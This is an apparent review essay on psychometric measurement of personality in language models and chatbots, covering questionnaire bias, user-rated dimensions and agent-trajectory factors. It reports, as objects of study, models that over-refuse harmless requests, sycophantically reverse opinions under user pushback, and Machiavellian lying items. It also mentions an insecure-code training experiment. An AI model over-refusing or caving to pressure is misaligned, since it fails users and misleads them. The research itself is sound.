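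More capable models did somewhat better. Bias fell only slightly with size among the 46 open models. But the ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had an average bias of .23, about half the open models' average of .48. The average human profile had a bias of .09. Half of the open models had no more than 7.5 billion parameters, so the main result applies more to small models than to the most capable ones.

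The models that Meyer and colleagues tested clustered near the middle of each trait instead of at the desirable end. This counts against another possible explanation for a large share for bias, that post-training had made the models equally agreeable and left few trait differences to find.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reports a more favorable result. When researchers repeated the questionnaires, the profiles contained stable information about which model had answered, so the scores are not pure noise. Models were harder to recognize across languages than within one. But Meyer and colleagues found that response biases were also stable within a model, at least on similar kinds of test, so a model could be recognizable merely by its habit of choosing 4. To show that the stable part is a trait, researchers would have to predict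 a model's answers to the reverse items from its answers to the forward ones.

### Answers that make a model look good

Reverse items can't detect social desirability. A model that describes itself as an ideal assistant will agree with "I finish what I start" and disagree with "I waste my time", as a conscientious person would. The calculation above counts these flattering answers as the trait.

Tosato and colleagues found that larger models gave more desirable answers, scoring higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism. Some scores were beyond the range typical of people. Larger models also answered more consistently, but this may be partly because their scores were so close to the ends of the scale that they had little room to vary.

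One remedy is to make the model choose between statements that are equally flattering. "I finish what I start" and "I sympathize with others' feelings" both sound good, so a model has to favor one for some other reason. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a Big Five questionnaire made of such pairs, with the two statements in each pair measuring different dimensions. In nine post-trained models, it reduced socially desirable answering compared with ordinary ratings, although the choices are still self-reports.

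### Knowing how traits go together

The case for applying human personality dimensions to language models relies partly on studies with much better results. Greg Serapio-García's team, whose work Zheng and colleagues discuss, tested whether models' personality scores were reliable and valid. According to Tosato and colleagues, the scores could be as reliable as people's, but only with certain prompts.

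Those prompts assigned the models characters. Serapio-García's team combined descriptions of imaginary people with descriptions of their personalities, which produced the varied answers the statistical tests required. If a prompt describes a very organized nurse, a good model will give her high scores for orderliness and low scores for carelessness. The five dimensions can then appear in the data because the model plays each person coherently. Such scores may help a developer check whether an assigned personality has taken effect, but they don't show that the models themselves differ along these five dimensions.

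Post-training still has some effect when a model is assigned a character. When Zheng and colleagues told models to be as disagreeable as possible, the models still mostly scored 2 or 3 out of 5 for agreeableness.

Another approach is to ask one model the same questions many times. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models to a questionnaire measuring six personality dimensions. One model gave identical answers to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. For the other two, the expected six-factor model produced no usable solution. The six-factor model also fit the answers of 365 people only moderately well, so a poor fit alone isn't proof that a trait is missing. Peereboom and colleagues also raise the more basic question of whether a language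 model resembles one person or a population. If it resembles one person, 400 runs are like 400 interviews with the same person, and we wouldn't expect them to show how people differ.

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, measured a model's internal activity instead of giving it a questionnaire. They first used 77 million volunteer ratings of fictional characters, on scales such as cowardly to brave, to calculate whether characters who scored high on one scale also tended to score high on another. They then had a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, describe how characters at the two ends of each scale would behave in various situations. From the difference in the model's internal activity between the two ends, they calculated a direction for each of 385 traits.

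The relationships between these directions closely matched those in the human ratings, with a correlation of .77, or .71 after the researchers removed pairs of near-synonyms. Some of the match depended on naming famous characters in the prompts, but on a smaller set of traits the correlation was still .64 without the names. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022), an earlier study of language models, also found that trait words relate to one another in much the same ways as in human ratings, but more strongly.

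So language models have learned a great deal about which traits go together. But a novelist may know that domineering people are often short-tempered, and write such people convincingly, without being either herself. A hundred novelists could share this knowledge and still differ from one another in ways that don't follow that pattern. Geng and colleagues studied only one model, so their results can't show how models differ. They also point out that the match doesn't establish that the model uses this structure.

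The structure also differs somewhat from the Big Five. Its two main axes, intellectual competence and social warmth, accounted for 59% of the variation among the trait directions. Psychologists had already found similar axes in people's impressions of others, but the dimensions we use to judge people needn't be the ones along which people vary.

What a model has learned about traits could still influence how training changes it. The insecure-code experiment suggests that a model may associate a narrow habit with a whole kind of person. If training for helpfulness works similarly, it might strengthen all the traits people associate with a good assistant, such as warmth, diligence and calm. Models with more of this training would then score better on several dimensions at once, and the dimensions could merge as they did in the 244-model study. No one has tested this explanation directly, but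 a researcher could train copies of one model to different degrees on warmth alone and check whether their diligence also changed.

### Whether missing affect explains the failure

In Meyer and colleagues' data, the correlations for neuroticism and conscientiousness were .68 and .64, with confidence intervals that almost completely overlap. If the Big Five failed in models because models lack feelings, neuroticism should have failed badly, and conscientiousness, whose items have little to do with feelings, should have mostly survived. Extraversion had the highest correlation of the five, although its items are mostly about behavior.

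The reworded questionnaires support the same conclusion. Tosato and colleagues replaced items about feelings with items about conduct, and the answers were no more stable. Measures of risk-taking had more response bias than the personality items (an average of .51, compared with .30), although they include choices between lotteries, which don't require a model to say anything about its feelings. Meyer and colleagues suggest that models may have seen more material about personality tests than about risk tests in training.

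Affect may matter a little. When we compare models with people rather than looking at models alone, the gap between the two correlations is largest for extraversion (1.56) and neuroticism (1.50) and smallest for conscientiousness (1.38) and agreeableness (1.30). The proprietary models' bias was also somewhat greater than the typical person's on neuroticism, but no greater on agreeableness or conscientiousness. With only ten proprietary models and wide confidence intervals, these differences could easily be due to chance. Even if real, they are small compared with the failure that all five dimensions share.

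The evidence is therefore mainly a reason to doubt questionnaires, and more broadly any test in which a model picks from a fixed set of answers. Psychologists count the lottery tasks as behavior, but a model still completes them by choosing A or B, and a preference for the letter B can look like a taste for risk. Nothing similar explains why Gemma broke down after repeated rejection or why Claude Opus 5.5 refused to copy a cheat. Those tests recorded what the models did over many steps, and the models differed clearly.

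Meyer and colleagues also consider the possibility that language models have no stable dispositions. They warn against concluding this too early, and the differences between models in distress and cheating are a good reason for caution. But a few clear differences don't show that models vary along five dimensions. Distress like Gemma's might go with carelessness in some models and with unusual care in others. Researchers would have to observe many kinds of behavior in many models before they could say which behaviors vary together.

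## Dimensions found in users' descriptions of chatbots

Because chatbots describe themselves unreliably, some researchers study how users describe them. They collect the words people use for chatbots and voice assistants, have a large group rate an assistant on each word, and run a factor analysis on the ratings. Psychologists found the Big Five in much the same way.

The resulting dimensions describe how an assistant appears to its users. A user may call Siri "moody" because she is annoyed that it misheard her three times. Her rating is evidence about her experience of Siri, but it doesn't show that Siri has moods.

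### Ten dimensions for voice assistants

In *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach* (2020), Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues studied Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant before today's chatbots existed. They asked 135 people for five adjectives describing an assistant, interviewed 30 people who had just used all three in a laboratory, and searched 30,000 app store reviews. Only 28 words came up in all three methods, while 493 came up in just one. The reviews added words such as "laggy", "magical" and "temperamental".

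The team then added 339 adjectives from an established list for describing people. Removing slang, ambiguous words and synonyms left 349 words, and 744 people rated their most-used assistant on each one. The ratings produced ten factors, which accounted for 49% of the variation.

| Dimension | Typical words, with loadings |
| --- | --- |
| Confrontational | abusive (.71), manipulative (.58) |
| Dysfunctional | lazy (.71), fearful (.69), inoperable (.57) |
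| Serviceable | informative (.56), thorough (.52), user-friendly (.50) |
| Unstable | nervous (.56), anxious (.48), easy-to-use (−.47) |
| Approachable | peaceful (.64), respectful (.53) |
| Social-entertaining | humorous (.69), chatty (.45), enthusiastic (.44) |
| Social-inclined | agreeable (.51), kind (.42) |
| Social-assisting | pragmatic (.61), diplomatic (.46), conscientious (.36) |
| Self-conscious | assertive (.45), creative (.42), proud (.39) |
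| Artificial | synthetic (.50), robotic (.49), monotonous (.43) |

Völkel and colleagues conclude that the Big Five doesn't describe assistants adequately, though parts of it are easy to recognize in the dimensions they found. Words for agreeableness are spread across the approachable, social-inclined and social-assisting dimensions. Words for extraversion are split between two dimensions, with "chatty" and "enthusiastic" in one and "assertive" in the other.

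These ratings can show only a limited amount about the assistants themselves. Three assistants can differ along at most two independent dimensions, just as any three points lie on a flat sheet. A set of ten dimensions must therefore come mostly from disagreements between people who rated the same assistant. About 305 people rated Google Assistant, and some may have rated it differently because they used it in a noisy kitchen or had an accent it handled badly.

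Others may just have had different rating habits. People who found their assistant more dysfunctional also tended to give it higher social-assisting ratings (a correlation of .24), although we wouldn't expect a lazy, forgetful assistant to seem especially vigilant and meticulous. Some raters probably called most words "typical". This is hard to check because the team kept only the positive word from pairs of opposites such as "honest" and "dishonest". Meyer and colleagues detected the same habit in language models by comparing their answers to opposite items.

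### Why users find emotional dimensions

In 2024, Nikola Kovačević and colleagues proposed eight dimensions for GPT-3, an early large language model: decency, profoundness, instability, vibrancy, engagement, neuroticism, serviceability and subservience. Although the dimensions were meant for a machine, two of them are emotional.

Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Fixed to Flexible*, gave 60 people a chatbot with a slider for each of these dimensions. The researchers defined each dimension in the chatbot's instructions. Instability ran from a calm tone to an erratic one, neuroticism from confidence to anxious self-doubt, and subservience from challenging the user to always agreeing. Under these definitions, instability and neuroticism are close to the two aspects of human neuroticism, volatility and withdrawal respectively. Kovačević's team may have meant something slightly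 different by the terms.

Few of the 60 people found either trait helpful, so people can evidently notice a trait in a chatbot without wanting it. When they named the traits that had supported them most, between 5 and 8 chose neuroticism, depending on the task, while about 40 chose engagement.

Emotional dimensions appear partly because people judge chatbots much as they judge each other. According to *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use*, users automatically assign a chatbot a personality whether or not its designer intended one. The word lists can encourage this. Völkel and colleagues' raters had to say how typical "jealous" was of their assistant, even if they would never have thought of the word themselves.

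People also use emotional words for things that don't work. Drivers call an old engine temperamental without believing it has a temper. The voice assistant ratings fit this explanation well, because "nervous" belongs to the same dimension as being hard to use, and "fearful" belongs to the same dimension as "inoperable".

Another explanation for language models is that they produce emotional text. A user who saw Gemma write distressed messages after repeated rejection would have good reason to rate it more neurotic than a model that calmly tried again. Her rating would reflect a real difference in behavior, though not necessarily in feeling.

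A researcher could separate these explanations by showing people unlabeled transcripts, some with outbursts like Gemma's and others with just as many wrong answers in a neutral tone. If the wrong answers given in a neutral tone also raised ratings of "nervous", people were partly using the word to mean "unreliable".

### The Artificial Personality Model

Dregger, Petz and colleagues (2026), in *The Artificial Personality Model*, combine human dimensions with ones made for machines. They define artificial personality entirely by behavior, because they don't assume that machines are conscious. Their starting model comes from a 2023 study in which Dregger asked experts which dimensions matter for chatbots. It has seven:

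- extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, from the Big Five
- humor and honesty, from the psychologist Sampo Paunonen's list of traits that the Big Five may miss
- artificiality and serviceability, from Völkel and colleagues

The experts rated extraversion and agreeableness as the most relevant dimensions. They considered neuroticism and openness less relevant to designing a chatbot, so the model leaves both out. But a dimension can apply to chatbots even if designers wouldn't want them to have it. The model covers manipulation, for example, though nobody wants a manipulative chatbot.

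The researchers wrote 127 statements about how a chatbot behaves, then cut them to 90 with the help of four specialists. Users fill in the resulting questionnaire, so it doesn't depend on the chatbot's description of itself. The researchers tried it in three experiments with 395 people in total.

In the first study, 172 people got film recommendations from GPT-4o. Depending on the group, the model was told to use aggressive, friendly or self-mocking humor, told to be serious, or given no instructions about personality. In the second, 88 people watched a video of a chatbot helping someone return a package. The chatbot provided a high, medium or low level of service, or gave GPT-4o's ordinary replies. In the third, 135 people asked GPT-4o mini whether emails were phishing attempts. The researchers varied how artificial the chatbot seemed, for example by having it greet people with "Human detected"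 (in German).

Factor analysis of the first experiment gave six interpretable factors, with loadings from .40 to .81. The third experiment gave seven, with loadings from .41 to .93. Each set accounted for about 44% of the variation. The second experiment had too few people for a stable factor analysis. The table shows the reliability of each dimension.

| Dimension | First experiment | Third experiment | An item |
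| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | .87 | .79 | "The system is polite in its dealings" |
| Service orientation | .88 | .91 | "The system is helpful" |
| Humor | .84 | .93 | "The system makes jokes about the user" |
| Artificiality | .65 | .74 | "The system hardly varies its tone" |
| Machiavellianism | .73 | .84 | "The system lies to the user" |
| Conscientiousness | .80 | Not found | "The system pursues a task until it is completed" |
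| Honesty | Not found | .80 | "The system clearly communicates its limitations" |

The seventh factor in the third experiment was cognitive flexibility, which the researchers set aside as an ability rather than a trait. Their revised core model has 41 items and consists of the first five dimensions in the table. A longer, 69-item version for research adds conscientiousness and honesty.

Agreeableness transferred best from the human model. It still included compassion, respect and trust, with "positive energy", originally part of extraversion, added to it. Conscientiousness transferred less well because its items formed a factor in only one experiment.

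Machiavellianism wasn't in the starting model. In both experiments, factor analysis grouped items about manipulation and control into this dimension, although the researchers had written them to measure honesty and artificiality.

### What happened to extraversion

Extraversion didn't emerge in either factor analysis, although the experts had rated it highly. The assertiveness items were especially unreliable, with a reliability of .22 in the second experiment, and rewriting them for the third didn't produce an extraversion factor.

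Dregger and colleagues suggest that sociability doesn't suit chatbots because they seldom start conversations, and that users don't want a machine with its own agenda. The second point explains why users might dislike assertiveness, but they can still recognize a trait they dislike.

Another explanation, suggested by the earlier studies, is that assertiveness means something different in an assistant. In people, taking charge tends to go with being warm and talkative. In the voice assistant ratings, "assertive" went with "independent" and "creative". For GPT-3, it was grouped with "efficient" and "precise" under serviceability. A chatbot that states its answer firmly may seem competent rather than outgoing.

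The design of the experiments also affects which factors emerge, because a factor can emerge only if ratings vary. The researchers didn't try to make some chatbots more extraverted than others. Humor was more likely to emerge in the first experiment because the instructions varied it directly. It's more impressive that humor emerged again in the third, where all the chatbots were discussing suspicious emails. An extraversion factor, which didn't emerge in these experiments, might emerge in one where some agents contacted people unprompted and others waited.

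### Differences between chatbots and differences between users

The researchers had designed each chatbot themselves, so they could check whether the scores matched the design. The aggressive humor scores clearly did. The chatbot instructed to be aggressive averaged 4.00 out of 5, and the one without personality instructions averaged 1.88. Differences between the five versions accounted for 61% of the variation in these scores.

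The Machiavellianism scores in the third experiment followed a different pattern. The version of the chatbot accounted for less than 1% of the variation, while users' general tendency to see human qualities in machines accounted for about 15%. This is surprising because the most artificial version was instructed to be intrusive and monitoring, which should have raised its score. The chatbot may have barely followed those instructions, or users may not have noticed the behavior. Reporting only that users saw Machiavellianism in the chatbot would therefore describe the users more than the chatbot.

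Users can recognize service orientation, since they gave very different ratings to chatbots with high and low service in the second experiment. However, GPT-4o's ordinary replies scored about as high as the replies written to show excellent service. If most commercial chatbots also score near the top, the dimension describes them accurately but won't distinguish them well.

### How the human inventory performed

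In the third experiment, people also rated the chatbot with the BFI-2-S, a 30-item Big Five questionnaire written for humans. Its items didn't form recognizable factors. When the researchers asked for five, the first mixed items from extraversion, agreeableness, neuroticism and openness. The reliabilities were poor too:

| Dimension | Reliability |
| --- | --- |
| Extraversion | .25 |
| Agreeableness | .42 |
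| Neuroticism | .42 |
| Conscientiousness | .46 |
| Openness | .53 |

Participants also rejected its items as unsuitable more often, with an average of 31 rejections per item compared with 20 for the new questionnaire.

The short length of the scales doesn't explain these figures. Tripling the extraversion scale from 6 items to 18 would raise its reliability only from .25 to .50, by the same formula as for combining raters: 3 × .25 / (1 + 2 × .25) = .50.

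The comparison favors the new questionnaire in other ways. Its designers formed the final scales after seeing which items went together in the same data, but scored the human inventory as originally planned. Half of the human inventory's items are reverse items, compared with only a few in the new questionnaire. As in Meyer and colleagues' data, a scale with few reverse items can look more reliable than it is. I expect the gap would shrink in a fairer comparison, but probably not disappear.

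The pattern also doesn't match the experts' judgments. Openness, which they had considered less relevant, had the highest reliability of the five, and extraversion had the lowest. Neuroticism was no less reliable than agreeableness, which the new model kept. With 135 people and low reliability for all five dimensions, these results are weak evidence in favor of openness or neuroticism, but they don't support leaving them out.

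### Old traits under new names

Dregger and colleagues object that researchers who start from data about machines may rediscover human traits and give them new names. They point to Völkel and colleagues' three dimensions that resemble agreeableness, and to the overlap between GPT-3's instability and human emotional stability. They have the same worry about the five factors that Contreras found in models' answers. A factor analysis can show that a group of items belongs together, but not whether psychologists already have a name for it.

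Later work by Kovačević's group gives this objection some support. It used five dimensions instead of eight, two of which had the familiar names conscientiousness and neuroticism.

Service partly matches human traits, although it may seem, like subservience and artificiality, to have no human counterpart. Its terms "thorough", "organized" and "dependable" are ordinary words for a conscientious person, and "intelligent" describes an ability. The rest mostly describes the quality of a product. Dregger and colleagues' items include "The system is easy to use" and "The system interacts without errors", which could equally describe a simple machine. It's also inconsistent to count error-free operation as personality after excluding cognitive flexibility as an ability.

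Subservience more closely resembles a human trait. Some psychologists include compliance in agreeableness, and "Respect authority" is an item used to measure politeness. A chatbot at the top of Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' scale always agrees with the user, which we would call sycophancy in an employee too. But the trait may combine with others in new ways. A chatbot could be rude and completely obedient, so researchers might need to score courtesy and deference separately, even if both belong to agreeableness in people.

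Artificiality has the strongest case for being a new dimension. We do call people robotic or fake, but personality tests for people don't need to measure how human they seem. Chatbots do vary in how human they seem. In the third experiment, the chatbot designed to seem artificial scored 4.06 for machine-likeness, compared with 2.30 for the one designed to seem human. But artificiality is partly a judgment about the overall impression a chatbot makes. A flat tone, a stock phrase and a suspiciously fast answer can all make it seem artificial, even if they don't come from one underlying tendency.

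Researchers could better settle the matter by having people rate the same chatbots on both old and new dimensions. If service orientation still predicted, for example, how a chatbot handles a difficult customer after controlling for conscientiousness and ability, it would be more than a new name. Dregger and colleagues had both sets of ratings in their third experiment, but didn't calculate the correlations because the human inventory was so unreliable. Two scales that measure the same thing should correlate at about the square root of the product of their reliabilities, which for the two agreeableness scales is √(.42 × .79), or .58. How close the actual correlation came to .58 would have helped show whether they measured the same trait.

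### What the questionnaire couldn't find

The new questionnaire had no scale for neuroticism or openness, so neither could appear in the revised model, and their absence isn't evidence that users don't perceive them. Völkel and colleagues included words such as "nervous" and "anxious", and found a dimension that contained them. The two studies' results on emotional dimensions differ largely because the researchers asked about different traits.

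The statement "The system keeps calm when problems arise" in Dregger and colleagues' questionnaire would fit easily into a test of emotional stability. They classify it under professionalism, which is part of service orientation in the longer version of their model. This is reasonable, since we also expect a good receptionist to be calm. But one item can't form a factor by itself. The researchers would need several items about calm, and some chatbots that lose their composure when told they are wrong, to find out whether users see emotional stability as a separate dimension.

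## Dimensions found in models' own answers and behavior

Users' ratings of a chatbot partly describe the users. Three studies from 2026 avoid this problem by using data from the models themselves. Contreras looked for dimensions in models' answers to questions about chatbot behavior. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, looked for them in records of agents at work. Jeong chose four tendencies in advance and wrote tests for them.

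### Five factors in models' self-descriptions

Contreras started from twelve ways earlier research suggests chatbots differ, such as agreeing too readily, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers. For each, he wrote 20 statements, which models rated from 1 to 5, and five scenarios with four possible responses. He used only the 240 statements in the factor analysis. A standard rule for choosing the number of factors gave 19, many of them small and hard to interpret, so he compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five. He then kept the 100 statements that clearly belonged to one factor.

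| Factor | Statements | How a high scorer answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness | 29 | Disagrees with "I give brief answers unless the user signals they want more depth" |
| Deference | 26 | Disagrees with "I acknowledge errors directly and move on to the corrected information" |
| Guardedness | 16 | Agrees with "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse" |
| Verbosity | 19 | Agrees with "I tend to end responses with a caveat or disclaimer" |
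| Boldness | 10 | Agrees with "I take creative risks in my responses" |

To check that the factors were stable, he extracted them separately from each half of the runs. He compared the two sets using Tucker's congruence, which is 1 when two factors have the same pattern of loadings. If a factor's loadings on three items are *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ in one analysis and *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ in the other, the congruence is the sum of the products *ab* divided by √(sum of *a*² × sum of *b*²). Loadings of .8, .6 and .1 in one half and .7, .7 and 0 in the other give .99. All five factors reached at least .957, above the .95 that researchers usually treat as a match.

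Both halves came from the same 25 models, though, so the match shows that these models answer consistently, but another 25 models might produce different factors. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, most of the structure survived, but the congruence for verbosity fell to .61 without OpenAI's four models.

A more serious problem is that, in the scoring key, all the statements within a factor point the same way. Agreeing always raises a model's scores for guardedness, verbosity and boldness and lowers its scores for responsiveness and deference. About half of the original statements were reverse items, but the factor analysis grouped statements by how models answered them, and no factor ended up with statements that balance each other.

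A model raises its responsiveness score by disagreeing with two nearly opposite statements: "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification" and "I follow a user's instructions exactly as stated". Gemma 3 27B agreed with nearly all of the 29 responsiveness statements, including ones that conflict. Its average answer was 4.51 out of 5, which gave it the lowest responsiveness score, 1.49. Human raters, however, found its replies about as responsive as the average model's.

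This is the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found in human questionnaires, so the high reliabilities of the five factors, from .93 to .97, are weak evidence that the factors are traits. Contreras acknowledges that agreement bias may have inflated them. The three largest correlations between models' factor scores also have the signs that a habit of agreeing would produce. Responsiveness rises with deference (.43) and falls with boldness (−.63), and deference falls with guardedness (−.64). The other correlations are weak, so a habit of agreeing can't explain all five factors.

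He also gave the models a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and concluded that his factors are distinct from the human dimensions, because none of the 25 correlations was significant after correcting for multiple tests. With 25 models, a correlation had to reach about .59 to be significant. The largest, between boldness and extraversion, was .53, which is too high to conclude that the two are unrelated. But it may not reflect a shared trait either. The reverse-scored extraversion items worked so badly that he used only the forward-scored ones, so a model that tends to agree with statements would score high on both scales.

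### What the self-descriptions predict

Models' self-descriptions matched human ratings only weakly (an average correlation of .09). For example, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while human raters placed it among the most guarded models. Self-descriptions also matched the behaviors Contreras counted only weakly. Models that described themselves as verbose didn't write noticeably longer replies (.12). They may have offered further help a little more often (.35), but that was the only clear sign of a link among the counted behaviors.

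The two kinds of self-report, statements and scenarios, didn't agree with each other either. Both were meant to measure the same twelve tendencies, but how models ranked on one was unrelated to how they ranked on the other, with an average correlation of −.07. This mismatch gives us reason to doubt the statements, the scenarios or both.

Self-reported responsiveness correlated more strongly with ratings from a panel of language models (.53) than with human ratings of responsiveness (.18). Models may describe themselves and rate others by a shared standard of how a good assistant sounds. With 25 models, the difference could be due to chance, but it is still a good reason not to test a model's self-report only against other models' ratings.

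### Filtering the records of agents at work

An agent's trajectory is the record of its messages, its tool use and often its reasoning. Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 trajectories that other researchers had published, from tasks that included programming, web browsing, research and customer service. They removed unsuitable records and kept at most 30 for each combination of model, task type and harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models for analysis.

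The researchers calculated 318 features for each trajectory. For 211 of these, another language model read every step and labeled short quotes from it with categories such as planning, reasoning or executing. They could then count, for example, how often an agent planned right after evaluating a result. The other 107 measure language use, such as the percentage of words that express positive emotion.

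A harness that tells every model to plan before acting will make them all look like planners. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated each value as a sum:

feature = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder

They estimated the task and harness effects and subtracted them. A feature then had to pass three filters:

- Stability: the researchers split each model's runs on a type of task into two random halves and correlated the averages of the halves. If that correlation is *r*, the stability is 2*r* / (1 + *r*), and it had to be at least .7.
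- Consistency: they correlated the models' averages on one type of task with their averages on another. Over all pairs of tasks, the mean correlation had to be at least .3.
- Discriminability: they divided the variance between models by the total of the variance between models and the variance within models. The result had to be at least .10.

Suppose the feature is the percentage of steps in which an agent states a plan, and four models score as follows.

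| Model | Coding, first half of runs | Coding, second half of runs | Web browsing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| B | 24 | 16 | 25 |
| C | 26 | 34 | 20 |
| D | 42 | 38 | 40 |

The two halves of the coding runs correlate at .85, so the stability is 2 × .85 / 1.85, or .92. The coding averages are 10, 20, 30 and 40, and they correlate with the web browsing scores at .84. The feature therefore passes the first two filters. It would fail the second if the models that planned most while coding planned least while browsing. For the third filter, suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between the models' true averages and 25 points between runs of a single model. The discriminability is then 10² / (10² + 25²), or .14, which is enough. If the standard deviation between models were only 5 points, the discriminability would be .04 and the feature would fail.

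The third threshold, .10, is low. At that level, nine tenths of the remaining variation is between runs of the same model, so a single run is a poor measure of the model. Averaging 30 runs raises the reliability to .77, by the formula for combining raters (30 × .10 / (1 + 29 × .10)). The consistency threshold is also modest, but Zhao and colleagues chose it because correlations between people's behavior in different situations rarely exceed .30.

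Of the 318 features, 179 were stable, 118 of those were also consistent, and 79 of those also passed the third filter, discriminability. The share of planning passed all three easily, with scores of .96 for stability, .52 for consistency and .24 for discriminability.

### Six factors in how agents act and write

Zhao and colleagues ran one factor analysis on the 31 remaining features of action and another on the 48 remaining features of language. The action analysis gave two factors, planful and deliberate, and the language analysis gave the other four.

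| Factor | What a high-scoring agent does | Examples | Correlation with task success | Correlation with release date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K3 | .38 | .42 |
| Deliberate | Analyzes what it has just seen before acting | Kimi K2.7 Code, Llama 3.1 70B | .06 | −.24 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | GPT-4o, Llama 3 models | .00 | −.36 |
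| Responsible | Uses words such as "we", "you" and "please" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | −.31 | −.68 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with remarks like "Great, I can see" | DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, MiniMax M2.1 | −.20 | −.53 |
| Absolutist | Often uses words such as "not", "never" and "always" | Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 | −.11 | −.06 |

Several of the names suggest more than the features measure. An agent that wrote "please" and "we" in every message would count as responsible even if it deleted the wrong folder. Agents labeled talkative don't necessarily write more. The strongest loading on the energetic factor (.86) is for a category of words about curiosity, so "inquisitive" would also have been a reasonable name.

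The names matter because the researchers used them to match the factors with the Big Five. The energetic factor correlated at only .07 with self-reported extraversion (p = .58). Planful correlated at .12 with conscientiousness, and responsible correlated at −.20 with agreeableness, where a positive correlation was expected. None of the matched correlations was significant. For people, Zhao and colleagues give about .30 as the usual correlation between a self-reported trait and matching behavior.

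They interpret this as a gap between what models say about themselves and what they do. Contreras's results make that plausible, but a poor match between the concepts would also produce low correlations. Extraversion includes taking the lead and enjoying company, and announcing that it will check a file is at best a small part of an agent's extraversion. Even an agent that described its extraversion perfectly might not score high on "energetic".

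Planful looks like the most useful of the six. It reappeared with a congruence of at least .97 each time the researchers removed one of the twelve task types and repeated the analysis, and so did deliberate. Absolutist was less robust, since its congruence fell to .61 without the software engineering tasks and it disappeared without the dialogues.

Agents that planned more also succeeded more often, but this doesn't show that planning helped them. Newer models plan more, and they are probably better at the tasks for other reasons. Planning would be a likelier cause if the same model, on the same task, succeeded more often in the runs where it planned more, although easy problems may also be easier to plan for.

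Release date accounts for about 46% of the variation in the responsible factor (.68²) and 28% in the energetic factor. These factors may largely reflect changing trends in post-training. They can still be traits of individual models, but a researcher would want to know whether models released in the same month still differ on them.

The labels behind planful and deliberate are also unreliable. A human annotator labeled 56 steps, and agreement with the labeling model was only .30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was .22 for planning and .14 for reasoning. The filters remove random errors but not consistent ones. If the labeling model regularly mislabeled one agent's phrasing as planning, that agent would look planful on every task, and the feature would pass all three filters.

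### Four tendencies chosen in advance

Jeong's Model Temperament Index covers four tendencies: reactivity, compliance, sociality and resilience. Jeong first considered a fifth, the internal consistency of a model's output, but dropped it because it depends on ability. Jeong fixed the list before testing, so the results can show how models score on these four but not whether a different set would describe them better.

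| Tendency | An example of the test | What the score measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactivity | Asking how to reduce staff turnover in two different wordings | How much the answer's content and length change |
| Compliance | Disagreeing with the model's opinion on remote work for five turns | How often the model reverses its opinion |
| Sociality | Asking how to shorten a project, with or without saying that the team is exhausted | How many more social and emotional words the model uses |
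| Resilience | Asking about Seoul on the false premise that it is no longer South Korea's capital | How much of its normal quality the answer keeps |

Jeong tested ten small models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, using about 193 runs for each. Jeong kept the developers' default instructions and set the sampling temperature to 0 so that differences would come mainly from the weights, which Jeong regards as a model's constitution. Simple programs did nearly all the scoring.

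The compliance test had a second part in which the model had to follow a rule about format, such as writing exactly three sentences. We might expect a model that follows instructions closely to give in to a user's opinion as well. Across the nine post-trained models, the two forms of compliance had a correlation of .002. Four of the models show how different the patterns were:

| Model | Format rules followed | Opinions reversed | Quality kept under false premises |
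| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3 8B | 95% | 0% | 81% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90% | 100% | 93% |
| Phi-4 mini | 74% | 0% | 93% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 68% | 70% | 83% |

Qwen 3 followed the format rules best and never changed its opinion, but it was the most easily misled by false premises. Gemma 2 gave up its opinion every time but mostly resisted the false premises. Even if the exact correlations are wrong, a developer who tests only whether a model gives in to a user's opinions could miss its tendency to accept false premises.

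With only nine models, the estimated correlation of .002 may be far off. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.66 to .67. Without SmolLM2 the correlation rises to .32, and without Phi-4 mini it falls to −.25. Jeong also notes that the models' scores for following format rules were all fairly similar, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The study shows that a model can score high on one kind of compliance without scoring high on the other, but not that the two are independent in general.

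The same applies to the claim that the four main tendencies are largely independent. All correlations between them were below .42 in size, but with nine models, only a correlation above about .67 would have been statistically significant. Jeong treats the figures as estimates that need replication.

A model can raise its sociality score by repeating the question. The program counts words such as "team" and "morale", and the emotional version of the project question says that the team is exhausted and morale is low. The program also counts phrases such as "let me know" and "keep in mind" as signs of sociality, while Contreras counted nearly the same phrases as signs of verbosity. Both readings are possible, so a researcher can't establish a dimension just by counting phrases and naming the total.

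Jeong compared the profiles of four models with their behavior in games. Mistral, which gave in to users fairly often, cooperated in every round of a trust game, even when the other player exploited it. But EXAONE 3.5 also cooperated in every round, though it never gave in to a user's opinion. Jeong made these comparisons after seeing the results and doesn't present them as quantitative predictions.

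### The three sets beside the Big Five

This table matches the dimensions by their content, since the correlations with Big Five questionnaires are weak, uncertain or missing.

| Human dimension | Contreras | Zhao and colleagues | Jeong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroticism | None | None | Reactivity and resilience, in small part |
| Extraversion | Boldness, in stating opinions | Energetic | Sociality, in part |
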